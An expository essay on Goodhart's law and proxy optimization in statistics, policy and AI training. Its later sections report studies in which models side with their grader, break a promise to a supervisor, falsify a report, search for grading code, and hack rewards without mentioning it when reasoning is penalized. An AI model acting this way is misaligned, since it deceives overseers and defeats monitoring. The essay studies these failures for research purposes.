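Longer answers are often better, even where length itself adds nothing, because writers who know more tend to write more, and readers value what they know. Picking the longer of two existing answers (selection) will therefore usually get you the better one, but padding the shorter answer (intervention) does not improve it.

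### Picking long answers and padding short ones

Suppose that an answer's informativeness I causes both its length L and its quality Q:

L = I + e

Q = I + f

Here e is the part of length L unrelated to informativeness I, and f is the part of quality Q unrelated to I. The variables I, e and f are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. L then has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with Q, so among existing answers, two extra units of length go with one extra unit of quality on average. Padding an answer by two units raises e by two and doesn't change Q. Padding it by one unit doesn't change Q either.

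More data would not reveal the problem, because even a million answers would only confirm the slope of one half. That slope correctly predicts the effect of selecting answers but not of padding them.

Suppose a writer's reward is the forecast's quality plus half a point per unit of padding, minus a penalty of (λ/2)a² for a units of padding. The writer will add 1/(2λ) units, so doubling λ halves the padding. If each unit also lowers quality by 0.1 points by wasting the reader's time, doubling λ halves that loss too. Padding never raises quality, however, so the best penalty is infinite. Under noise, by contrast, the best amount of shrinkage was between none and total.

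Padding can also make length a worse guide to quality for people who only select among answers. If padding has a variance of 2 across answers, the variance of length doubles to 4, while its covariance with quality stays at 1. An answer that is two units longer is then, on average, only half a unit better instead of one.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal failure by what the optimizer acts on.

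In the length example, intervening on the **shared cause** of length and quality means making answers more informative, which does raise quality. But if every answer ends up equally informative, the remaining differences in length are accidental and no longer help anyone pick the better answer. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes scores on two tests less correlated. A milder intervention preserves part of the correlation between length and quality. If it cuts the variance of informativeness to a quarter instead of zero, the slope of quality on length falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

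A goal can raise its proxy through an intermediary. Pupils who understand a subject finish their coursework, and finished coursework earns marks. If a school gives pupils finished coursework, marks rise without any gain in understanding, and the two become unrelated.

Some actions change the metric directly, such as padding a text when length is the metric, or rewriting the grade book. How the goal and the metric were connected before makes no difference.

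Only acting on the shared cause raises the goal. In the other two cases, restraint limits how many marks become meaningless but doesn't make the intervention useful.

A mistaken belief about causes does not by itself produce causal failure. Someone who wrongly thinks that length causes quality, but only picks among existing answers, still predicts quality correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the errors that can arise in such cases as regressional or extremal. For example, if all the candidates are equally informative, length does not predict quality, which resembles a change of regime. Understanding the causes correctly does not preserve the proxy either, because intervening on it breaks its link to the goal.

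### When a milder intervention works better

Restraint does help if a small intervention leaves the causal structure mostly intact and a large one doesn't. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but building many in one area slows the wind. Suppose that each windmill lowers the wind speed across the whole site by 1 percent of its original value. Power is proportional to the cube of wind speed, so 5 windmills produce as much as 4.3 would in undisturbed wind, 25 produce as much as 10.5, and 50 produce only as much as 6.3. As with extremal failure, the regulator needs to know where to stop, but here a small trial gives a warning because the first 5 windmills already produce 14 percent less power than forecast.

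Restraint can also help by limiting an optimizer to choosing among ordinary outputs rather than producing new kinds of output. Best-of-n sampling only picks from answers that the base policy wrote. In the length example, the longest of 16 answers is on average 2.5 units longer than a typical answer and 1.25 points better.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same property in theory. The best policy under the penalty only reweights the base policy's answers by score, so the average quality at any given score stays the same. If the score is length and β = 1, this policy raises I and e by one unit each, so answers become two units longer and one point better, as expected from the correlation among existing answers.

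This depends on whether training can reach that policy. A model may easily learn to write more words but be unable to learn more facts. Under the same penalty, it would pad by one unit and improve nothing. A stronger penalty would reduce the padding but would not add any information.

### Why causal failure can look like noise

The length example comes from Gao and colleagues, who treat causal failure as a generalization of regressional failure. The goal lags behind the proxy whether the extra score came from luck or from padding, so a plot of goal against proxy looks much the same for both failures. But the remedies differ, because averaging several scores removes independent errors but not a preference for length that all the scores share.

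Gao and colleagues also analyze periodically training a new reward model on fresh human feedback. If the coefficients of their curve stay constant, splitting a run into k rounds adds βd·log k to the goal score but does not change the regressional part. The assumption of constant coefficients is doubtful for causal failure, because if the fresh comparisons include padded answers, people will have no reason to prefer them, and the new reward model should give length less weight.

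Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi treat causality as the central question in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper. They conclude that a model that learns without accounting for causal structure can end up with a proxy that departs from the goal. They distinguish ordinary confounding, where a shared cause drives both the proxy and the goal, from what they call mirror confounding and from a cascading structure. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' view, because different causal structures can produce similar score curves. But developers therefore can't determine which remedy to use from the curves alone.

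### Spurious features in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied when it teaches a model to rely on spurious features, which go with people's choices in the training data but don't make an answer better. For a simplified linear model that stays close to its starting point, they show that training with unlimited data changes the feature weights by

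(2/β) · Σ⁻¹μ

where μ lists the average differences in features between preferred and rejected answers, Σ holds the average products of those differences, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. A spurious feature can gain weight because preferred answers have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a useful feature. Doubling β halves the change in every weight, useful or spurious. The stronger penalty makes the model more timid but leaves the mix of what it has learned the same.

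Moya and colleagues prove that spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, meaning nonzero outside special cases. In one important special case, people's choices follow the standard logistic model, and quality is a weighted sum of useful features available to the model. The best fit to unlimited data then gives spurious features no weight. Reliance on spurious features can therefore persist only if at least one of these conditions fails, which is likely in a real language model.

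In that special case, restraining the fitting can even create the problem. In the earlier example, suppose a linear model predicts quality from informativeness and length. With unlimited data and no penalty, it gives informativeness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0. A ridge penalty of λ = 1 changes these weights to 0.4 and 0.2, and λ = 10 makes them almost equal, at about 0.08 each. Early stopping has a similar effect, because the first step of gradient descent gives both features the same weight and only later steps remove the weight on length.

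*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues that the weight on a spurious feature grows during training. If so, stopping early would limit that weight, but it can leave the spurious feature with a larger share of the total weight, as the length example shows.

Restraint is more useful once the average difference between preferred and rejected answers has been removed. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a model's factual knowledge, does this for style. Style can still gain weight because it correlates with factual content, so the method relies on a limited training budget to keep this effect small. This makes sense because the earliest updates follow the average differences, which are now zero for style.

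### Tie training

Moya and colleagues' own remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and to label one answer in each pair as preferred at random. If the model scores the two answers m apart, the average loss over both possible labels is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and 1.13 when m is 2, so training pushes the scores together. Useful features are equal within a tie, so only the spurious weights have to change. In the linear theory, if ties make up 30 percent of the pairs and their spurious features vary five times as much as in ordinary pairs, spurious weights should shrink to about a third of their former size.

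To test this in a language model, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs of hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven irrelevant attributes, including street number and lobby size, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The table shows percentage accuracy when the researchers kept, removed or reversed this correlation in the test data. When they included ties, these made up 30 percent of the pairs. In high-contrast ties, one hotel had the best irrelevant attributes and the other had the worst.

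| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so quantity alone can't explain the 10-point difference between them in the last column. The ties didn't completely remove the reliance on irrelevant attributes, since a model that ignored them should do about equally well on all three tests. In a separate sweep, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11.4 points when just 10 percent of the pairs were ties.

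More ordinary data did not help in a related experiment with a small neural network. When the correlation was reversed, the network's accuracy stayed at around 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70 percent.

Mathematically, ties act like a ridge penalty on the spurious weights alone, and Moya and colleagues call the effect regularization. But ties don't change the training objective or limit how strongly it is optimized. The improvement comes from new information about which differences don't matter. Without that information, an ordinary penalty shrinks useful weights too.

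A commenter on the researchers' blog post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, objected that weakening the correlation by changing the dataset seemed "somewhat like cheating". The reply was that this change is especially easy to make, because nobody has to identify the spurious features as long as some ties differ in them. Someone still has to recognize when answers are equally good, though. If the best anyone can do is judge carefully how good an answer seems, ties can reduce reliance on features that impress a hasty judge, but they can't correct the careful judge's mistakes.

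Some ties are much more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then chose the ties whose two answers it scored most differently. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 chosen ties gave 92.1 percent accuracy, and 500 random ones gave 74.6 percent. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis during training, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent. These experiments used attributes that the researchers could change at will, and constructing reliable ties from natural preference data remains an open problem.

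### What repairs a missing causal link

The most direct repair is an experiment that changes the proxy and measures the effect on the goal. In the length example, a developer could pad 64 answers by two units, leave another 64 alone, and have people rate them all. If the ratings measure quality accurately, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.25, which is small enough to distinguish the forecast gain of 1 from no gain. A developer could not make that distinction from unpadded answers alone, even with a million of them.

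A reinforcement learning agent can run experiments of this kind as it learns. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) gives a simple example in which acting on a correlate of the goal did not achieve the goal. An off-policy method, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, learned to act on the correlate, while an on-policy method, which learns from the results of its current policy's actions, did not. But acting exposes the mistake only if the reward reflects the goal. If a reward model gives padded answers higher scores, a language model trained on those scores learns to pad more.

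A causal model can replace the experiment if someone knows the shared cause and can measure it. In the example, length and quality are unrelated among equally informative answers, so comparing those answers shows that length adds nothing to quality. This comparison is impossible if informativeness cannot be measured.

Developers can also take a known spurious feature out of the proxy. Moya, Matlia and colleagues list methods that penalize length during training or separate it from quality inside the reward model. This removes the incentive to pad answers, but it can also discard useful information, because length helps identify the better of two unpadded answers. Removing length may therefore be better for developers who train a model to write new answers, but worse for those who only want to choose among existing ones.

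## Does restraint help when someone is gaming the proxy?

A writer who pads answers to earn a length bonus is gaming the proxy, and will pad less if the bonus is smaller. Length then becomes a better guide to quality. Restraint can therefore work on outside agents by changing their behavior. A model that has learned in training to please its grader is a harder case, because the same optimization that rewards gaming also creates the tendency to game.

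### Giving a score less weight

Suppose that true quality V varies across schools with a variance of 1, and that the authority estimates it by multiplying each school's test score U by a weight w. A school that inflates its score by a points raises its estimate by wa. If this costs the school a²/(2g), where g is its propensity to game, it will choose a = wg. The score is then U = V + wg, and the authority's error is

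wU − V = w²g − (1 − w)V

If g also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to V, and we measure everything from its average, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

An authority that ignores the scores has an error of 1. Before anyone used the scores, they equalled true quality, so a naive authority sets w, the weight it puts on them, to 1. Gaming then makes its error 1 as well, so using the scores is no better than ignoring them. If the authority measures true quality again and refits, the best new weight given the current gaming is 1/(1 + w²). Repeated refitting moves the weight from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and so on, until it settles at 0.68 with an error of 0.32. An authority that commits in advance to a weight of 0.59 does slightly better, with an error of 0.29.

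This example comes from Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), which proves that, for linear rules like this one, the best committed weight is always lower than any positive weight that refitting would leave unchanged. At 0.68 the authority is already making the best use of its data, so a slightly lower weight loses almost no accuracy but already reduces gaming. Lowering the weight to 0.59 removes 0.06 of error by making the scores more informative and adds 0.03 by underusing them.

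To keep this gain, the authority has to hold the weight at 0.59, even though refitting it after schools have adjusted would give 0.74. Competition makes this even harder. If hundreds of colleges use the same admissions test, a college that underweights it makes its own decisions worse and barely changes how much applicants cram. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government, or colluding colleges, might have to impose the lower weight.

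Shrinkage against gaming should persist as data accumulate, unlike shrinkage against noise, which should fade. Even with a million schools, the best weight is still 0.59, because it depends on how schools respond.

### When underweighting is the wrong correction

The loss of information comes from differences in gaming. If every school had the same g, all the scores would rise by the same amount, and the authority could simply subtract it. (A maximum score can also destroy information, by bunching schools at the top, and Frankel and Kartik show that a lower weight helps in a simple model of that case too.)

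The best committed weight also depends on which schools game. If weak schools inflate their scores most, the scores bunch together, and each remaining point of difference reflects more than a point of true quality. The best committed weight can then exceed the naive weight of 1, though it is lower than the weight refitting would produce. In an extreme case, where the weakest schools are almost exactly the ones that game most, refitting can do almost no better than ignoring the scores, while the best committed weight is almost perfectly accurate.

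The advice can also reverse if the authority values the ability that gaming reveals. A student who is good at preparing for a test may also be good at preparing for university exams. In the example, if the authority wants to predict a mix of gaming ability and V, with more than 38 percent of the weight on gaming ability, the best committed weight is above the refitted one. The same can happen if an employer wants the extra effort itself. But if the authority also cares about the time schools waste on gaming, it should lower the weight further.

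### Which penalty fits which kind of gaming?

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider penalized regression when a model is trained on clean data and then used on people who alter their features in response. Suppose raising any feature by an amount *a* costs a person (*c*/2)*a*². The person then raises a feature with weight *b* by *b*/*c*, which adds *b*²/*c* to the prediction. Summed over the features, the distortion is proportional to the sum of squared weights, which is the ridge penalty.

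If raising a feature takes almost no effort up to some limit and is prohibitively hard beyond it, everyone raises it to the limit, whatever its weight. The distortion is then proportional to the absolute value of b, so the matching penalty is the lasso, which penalizes absolute weights and often sets some of them to zero. Neither penalty fits if the effort depends on the percentage change. Someone with an income of 200,000 can then add ten times as much as someone with 20,000 for the same effort, so the distortion depends on the person as well as on the weights.

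Hennessy and Goodhart offer a more direct method when the costs are known. For each candidate set of weights, the developer works out how people would respond, alters the training data to match, and measures the fit. This is more a correction than a form of restraint. Frankel and Kartik note that most of the analysis concerns manipulation that destroys no information once someone accounts for it properly.

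### Cheap falsification

Restraint preserves much less of a score's value when gaming is easy. Let k measure how strongly schools respond to a given weight, with k = 1 in the example above. The error is then (1 − w)² + k²w⁴. The table shows the error at three weights, which are given in brackets.

| Response k | Naive weight | Weight that refitting leaves unchanged | Best committed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
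| 0.5 | 0.25 (1) | 0.15 (0.85) | 0.14 (0.77) |
| 1 | 1.00 (1) | 0.32 (0.68) | 0.29 (0.59) |
| 3 | 9.00 (1) | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.56 (0.33) |
| 10 | 100.00 (1) | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.77 (0.16) |

Restraint always prevents disaster here, but at k = 10 the best rule is only 23 percent more accurate than ignoring the scores. Most of the improvement over the naive weight comes simply from accounting for gaming. Frankel and Kartik prove that, when quality and gaming are unrelated, the committed weight is at least 79 percent of the refitted one.

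Repeated refitting never settles on a weight when k is above 2. At k = 3, it eventually alternates between 0.87 and 0.13, because heavy use of the scores provokes gaming, while light use makes them accurate again and so leads the authority back to heavy use. An authority in this position gains more from committing to a moderate weight than the table suggests.

Deterring gaming can reduce error more than any choice of weight. If inspections halved the gaming response k from 1 to 0.5, the error would fall from 0.29 to 0.14. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) calls audit risk the missing lever in this field.

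### Pass marks and lotteries

Many decisions have only two outcomes, such as admission or rejection. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model them as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" can then alter the features the rule uses, subject to a cost function. The Jury wants to classify people by their original features. When the cost function is of a type called separable, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method whose error comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

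The best response to gaming may be a stricter rule instead of a milder one. Suppose that ability has a standard normal distribution, that a college wants to admit everyone with an ability of at least 1, and that half the applicants can inflate their scores. The cost of inflating is proportional to the amount, and a place is worth the cost of up to half a point. With a pass mark of 1, the college misjudges 7.5 percent of applicants, all of them unqualified people who inflated their way in. Raising the mark to 1.5 keeps them out but also rejects some qualified people who can't inflate. The college then misjudges 4.6 percent of applicants, the lowest share possible with any pass mark.

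A lottery can remove the incentive to inflate scores if the chance of admission rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.7 to 1 at a score of 1.3. Inflating a score by half a point then raises the chance of admission by at most five sixths, but the burden of doing so equals the value of a certain place, so nobody inflates. The lottery misjudges only 3.6 percent of applicants. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue for random allocation on similar grounds, because it can improve accuracy and reduce spending on manipulation.

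This advantage also disappears when scores are easy to inflate. If a place were worth the effort of inflating a score by two points, the lottery would have to spread over more than two points to deter everyone. Even the best-placed lottery of that width gives the wrong result for nearly 10 percent of applicants, compared with 7.9 percent for a hard pass mark of 3.

Finding the best rule may also be impractical outside special cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule in every case.

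### When the agent chooses first

So far, agents have responded to a reward that the regulator controls. Manheim and Garrabrant also model agents who select before the regulator does and don't need its reward. They associate this situation with Campbell's law, which is closely related to Goodhart's. The regulator's metric is its goal plus an error X. The agent's metric is its own goal multiplied by X, and the agent keeps the options where this product is high.

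For example, a publisher might submit to the authority only its profitable curricula whose test scores overstate their benefit to pupils and its unprofitable ones whose scores understate it. Submitting the unprofitable ones does the publisher little harm because the authority will rarely choose them. Suppose that benefit, profit and error in the score are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the publisher withholds only the half of its curricula for which profit times error is negative. If the authority then chooses from the top 1 percent by score, the average profit of its choice is 0.79, compared with 0 if the publisher had submitted everything.

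Restraint is a poor defence in this model because it reduces the benefit to pupils by a larger share than it reduces the publisher's profit. If the authority chooses from the top half instead, the publisher's average profit falls to 0.40, but the average benefit to pupils falls from 1.88 to 0.56.

The publisher's weak selection doesn't harm pupils here, because the chosen curricula benefit them as much as they would have without selection. Stronger selection does harm them. If the publisher submits only the top tenth of its curricula by the product, the variance of the error rises from 1 to about 2.3, and the scores become a much worse guide to benefit. Conflicting goals would also cause harm, for instance if the most profitable curricula taught the least.

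Other failures begin with an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call them cobra effects, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The bounty gave people a reason to increase the number of dead cobras turned in, and they did it by breeding, which had not affected that number before. A lower bounty can help, but only if honest work is cheaper than gaming. If catching a wild cobra costs 3 rupees and breeding one costs 5, a bounty of 4 makes catching profitable but not breeding. If breeding costs 2, any bounty large enough to pay for catching also pays for breeding.

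In a "non-causal" cobra effect, people pursue the metric by selection alone and run into noise or extreme values. A regulator can then suffer from overoptimization without optimizing hard itself. For example, if an education authority pays for scores, a school might pick its teaching methods from thousands of candidates. The limits on search discussed earlier would have to apply to the school.

### Could optimizing harder help?

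In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant tentatively suggests optimizing harder instead, using a proxy so simple and optimization so strong that adversaries have almost no influence over which option wins. In his example, someone uses a complicated search to find a plan for reaching Mars. An adversary inside the search might propose building a superintelligence that gets people to Mars and also kills them. If speed is the only criterion, that plan might lose to a faster one that only gets people to Mars.

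Garrabrant stresses that this is not a good plan, only the best he had. The fastest route to Mars would probably involve acceleration that no passenger could survive, so the search would avoid the adversary but run into extremal failure. He also says that an adversary can more easily manipulate the few options with extreme proxy values than all the ordinary ones, which is a reason to hold back. Which consideration matters more depends on whether the adversary can add its baggage without lowering the proxy score. If it can, harder optimization doesn't remove the baggage.

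Keeping the proxy secret is another defence, though Garrabrant doubts it would work against a superintelligent adversary. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) adds randomizing the metric, using several metrics, and choosing the metric after people have acted. All of these make gaming less rewarding without requiring the authority to give up information it already has. But secrecy can undermine trust, and people who don't know what an organization is measuring may not understand what it wants from them.

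### Models that follow the grader

An outside agent is inclined to game the proxy before the authority gives it any weight. Training can create that inclination in a model, because a policy that learns what its grader rewards will tend to score well on almost any task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary tests, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

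Researchers tested whether a model sides with its automated grader or with OpenAI's leadership by changing its beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is siding with the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognized the test.

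Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

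They then tested the model on a task where honesty conflicted with finishing. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a percentage.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
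| Late | 87 | 9 |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

Less training would probably have produced a model that depended less on the grader, but not necessarily a more honest one. The early checkpoint broke its promise more often than the late one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Stopping early would also have given up the abilities that the run was meant to develop, and it would not have removed the problem, since both checkpoints sometimes searched for the code that graded them.

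The behaviour that training rewards may matter as much as how long training lasts. In a simple coding test, the choices of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points. After training that led it to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The o3 checkpoints come from a single run, so they can't show whether the same amount of training with better graders would have had the same effect.

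Further training may not remove the tendency to game the proxy either. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong proxy is to add training cases where the proxy and the goal differ. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward in those cases gets the full reward, so training has nothing to penalize. The model may learn only that this grader rewards honesty in this setting.

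For the same reason, good behavior in tests is ambiguous. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news, and suggests that cheating need not increase with each generation. But better behavior by itself doesn't show whether a model follows its developer's intentions or has learned that graders now punish cheating.

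### Penalizing the signs of gaming

A developer might instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and penalize any mention of a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, estimates the effect of training on a model's written reasoning from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

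If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused their decline. That comparison doesn't show that the pressure also caused the extra hacking, which could have come from the rest of the training.

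A penalty on visible signs of hacking changes which behavior earns the most reward, while a limit on optimization changes how far the model moves towards that behavior. Suppose a base policy attempts a problem honestly 90 percent of the time, hacks openly 8.9 percent of the time and hacks silently 1.1 percent of the time. Hacks earn 1 and honest attempts earn 0, because the problem is too hard to solve honestly. Mentioning a hack incurs a penalty of 1, so open hacks also earn 0 overall. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β reweights the base policy as described earlier, and the table gives the resulting percentages.

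| Strength of KL penalty | Penalty for mentioning hacks | Honest | Open hack | Silent hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (β = 1) | No | 77 | 21 | 3 |
| Strong (β = 1) | Yes | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| Weak (β = 0.25) | No | 14 | 76 | 9 |
| Weak (β = 0.25) | Yes | 57 | 6 | 38 |

Without a penalty for mentioning hacks, 11 percent of hacks are silent (not mentioned in the reasoning) whether the KL penalty is strong or weak, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is equally useful under both. Adding a penalty for mentioning hacks reduces overall hacking under both KL penalties. Silent hacks barely increase under the strong KL penalty but become four times as common under the weak one. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* likewise found that including a monitor that reads the reasoning in the reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents when optimization is light.

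A model can also game a proxy without showing it in its written reasoning before anyone penalizes that reasoning. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task "metagaming" and warns that it may not remain legible in what a model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A developer who leaves the written reasoning alone avoids teaching the model to hide more, but still can't assume the reasoning shows everything.

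## What can restraint do when the target itself is systematically wrong?

The earlier shrinkage example assumed that the noise in a school's scores averages zero. Suppose instead that the school marks its own tests and is always a point too generous, or always a point too harsh. Every score then contains the same error, so comparing the scores with each other won't reveal it.

### Shrinking a biased score

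Let the true value and the noise variance again both be 4. The scores now average 5 if the marking is generous and 3 if it is harsh. The authority can't observe the true value, so it chooses the shrinkage factor that best predicts the average score, as it would by testing on held-out scores. That factor is 25/29, or 0.86, for generous marking and 9/13, or 0.69, for harsh marking. The table gives the expected squared error against the true value.

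| Estimate | Generous marking | Harsh marking |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| One measurement, shrunk | 3.07 | 5.62 |
| Average of 100 measurements | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Average of 100 measurements, shrunk | 1.02 | 1.07 |

With one generous measurement, shrinkage lowers the average estimate from 5 to 4.31, which is closer to 4, so both bias and variance fall. With one harsh measurement, it lowers the average from 3 to 2.08, and the extra bias outweighs the reduction in variance. The authority gains in the generous case only because shrinking toward the anchor, zero, moves the score in the right direction. It can't tell from the scores which case it is in.

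With 100 measurements, the same procedure chooses factors of 0.998 and 0.996. The average score now predicts future scores almost perfectly, so tuning on held-out data leads to almost no shrinkage. The error stays near 1, the square of the bias. Tuning restraint on the proxy therefore produces less restraint as data accumulate, even though the bias stays the same.

An authority that could check the true value would do much better. For 100 generous measurements, it would choose a factor of about 0.8 and cut the error to 0.03. For 100 harsh ones, it would multiply by about 1.33, the opposite of shrinkage. The improvement comes from information about the goal. Even with that information, a multiplier is the wrong correction, because multiplying by 0.8 would turn another generous school's score of 11 into 8.8 when its true value is 10. Subtracting a point would be right for both schools.

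If every school added one extra point to every mark, the ranking would still be correct. An error that varies between options is worse, because a search will favor the options whose scores it inflates most. A model in training can also learn to produce such options.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could plant errors in the verifier and still track true accuracy.

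Some verifiers reversed a fixed share of verdicts at random. Others made systematic errors, such as rejecting correct answers that contained a displayed formula or accepting any answer that contained a chosen word. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps.

| Verifier's errors | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
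| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues describe random errors and systematic rejections as delaying learning, which agrees with the theory that random noise only slows it. But the delay can be long. When the verifier randomly rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind at the end of the run. Systematic rejections often did less harm because the models could learn to avoid whatever caused them.

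When the verifier systematically accepted certain wrong answers, the models instead learned to produce them. With a verifier that accepted near misses, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. After that, almost every answer to a given question earned the same reward, so the models had almost no reward differences to learn from, and accuracy plateaued.

The two trigger words led to different habits. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and made up its output. Early stopping can't raise accuracy that has plateaued without ever falling. It could prevent a collapse in accuracy, but at best the model would keep what it had learned before the bad habit took over.

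The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, so it isn't confined to small models. But all these runs used the same arithmetic task, with errors designed by the researchers. Real verifiers may make several kinds of mistake at once.

Another controlled experiment suggests that false acceptances do more damage than false rejections, even when the total error is the same. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) held the total constant and found that final performance rose as they shifted the error from over-rewarding wrong answers to under-rewarding correct ones. A false acceptance pushes the model towards wrong answers, whereas a false rejection weakens the push towards correct ones.

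Tan and colleagues focused mainly on models that reward themselves by treating their own most common answer as correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and a model answers 12 six times, 15 three times and 20 once. A majority vote gives each 12 a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong.

A softer rule rewards each answer by its share of the sample, so each 12 earns 0.6 and each 15 earns 0.3. This restraint on the proxy reduces the average reward error from 0.9 to 0.58. But a 12 still earns twice as much as a 15, so training makes 12 more common, which raises its reward further. In Tan and colleagues' runs, reward errors accumulated this way under both rules. Combining answers from several different models weakened this feedback loop, because a mistake then earned a high reward only if it was common among all of them.

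### Why the initial error rate predicts so little

When a verifier's errors are random, its false acceptance and false rejection rates stay fixed, so they determine whether training improves the model. Systematic error rates change as the model changes its answers. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic, but later than usual.

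A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can still produce worse results. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and restricted the near misses it accepted to those above the true answer, or to those below it. Each version accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the original but produced worse results, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors reward a model for consistently overestimating or underestimating, while two-sided errors at least keep its guesses centered on the truth.

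To find a better predictor than the error rate, they used three-word phrases as triggers, with a separate training run for each. They also calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, which measures whether a perfect verifier scores answers containing the phrase higher or lower than other answers to the same question. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
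|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
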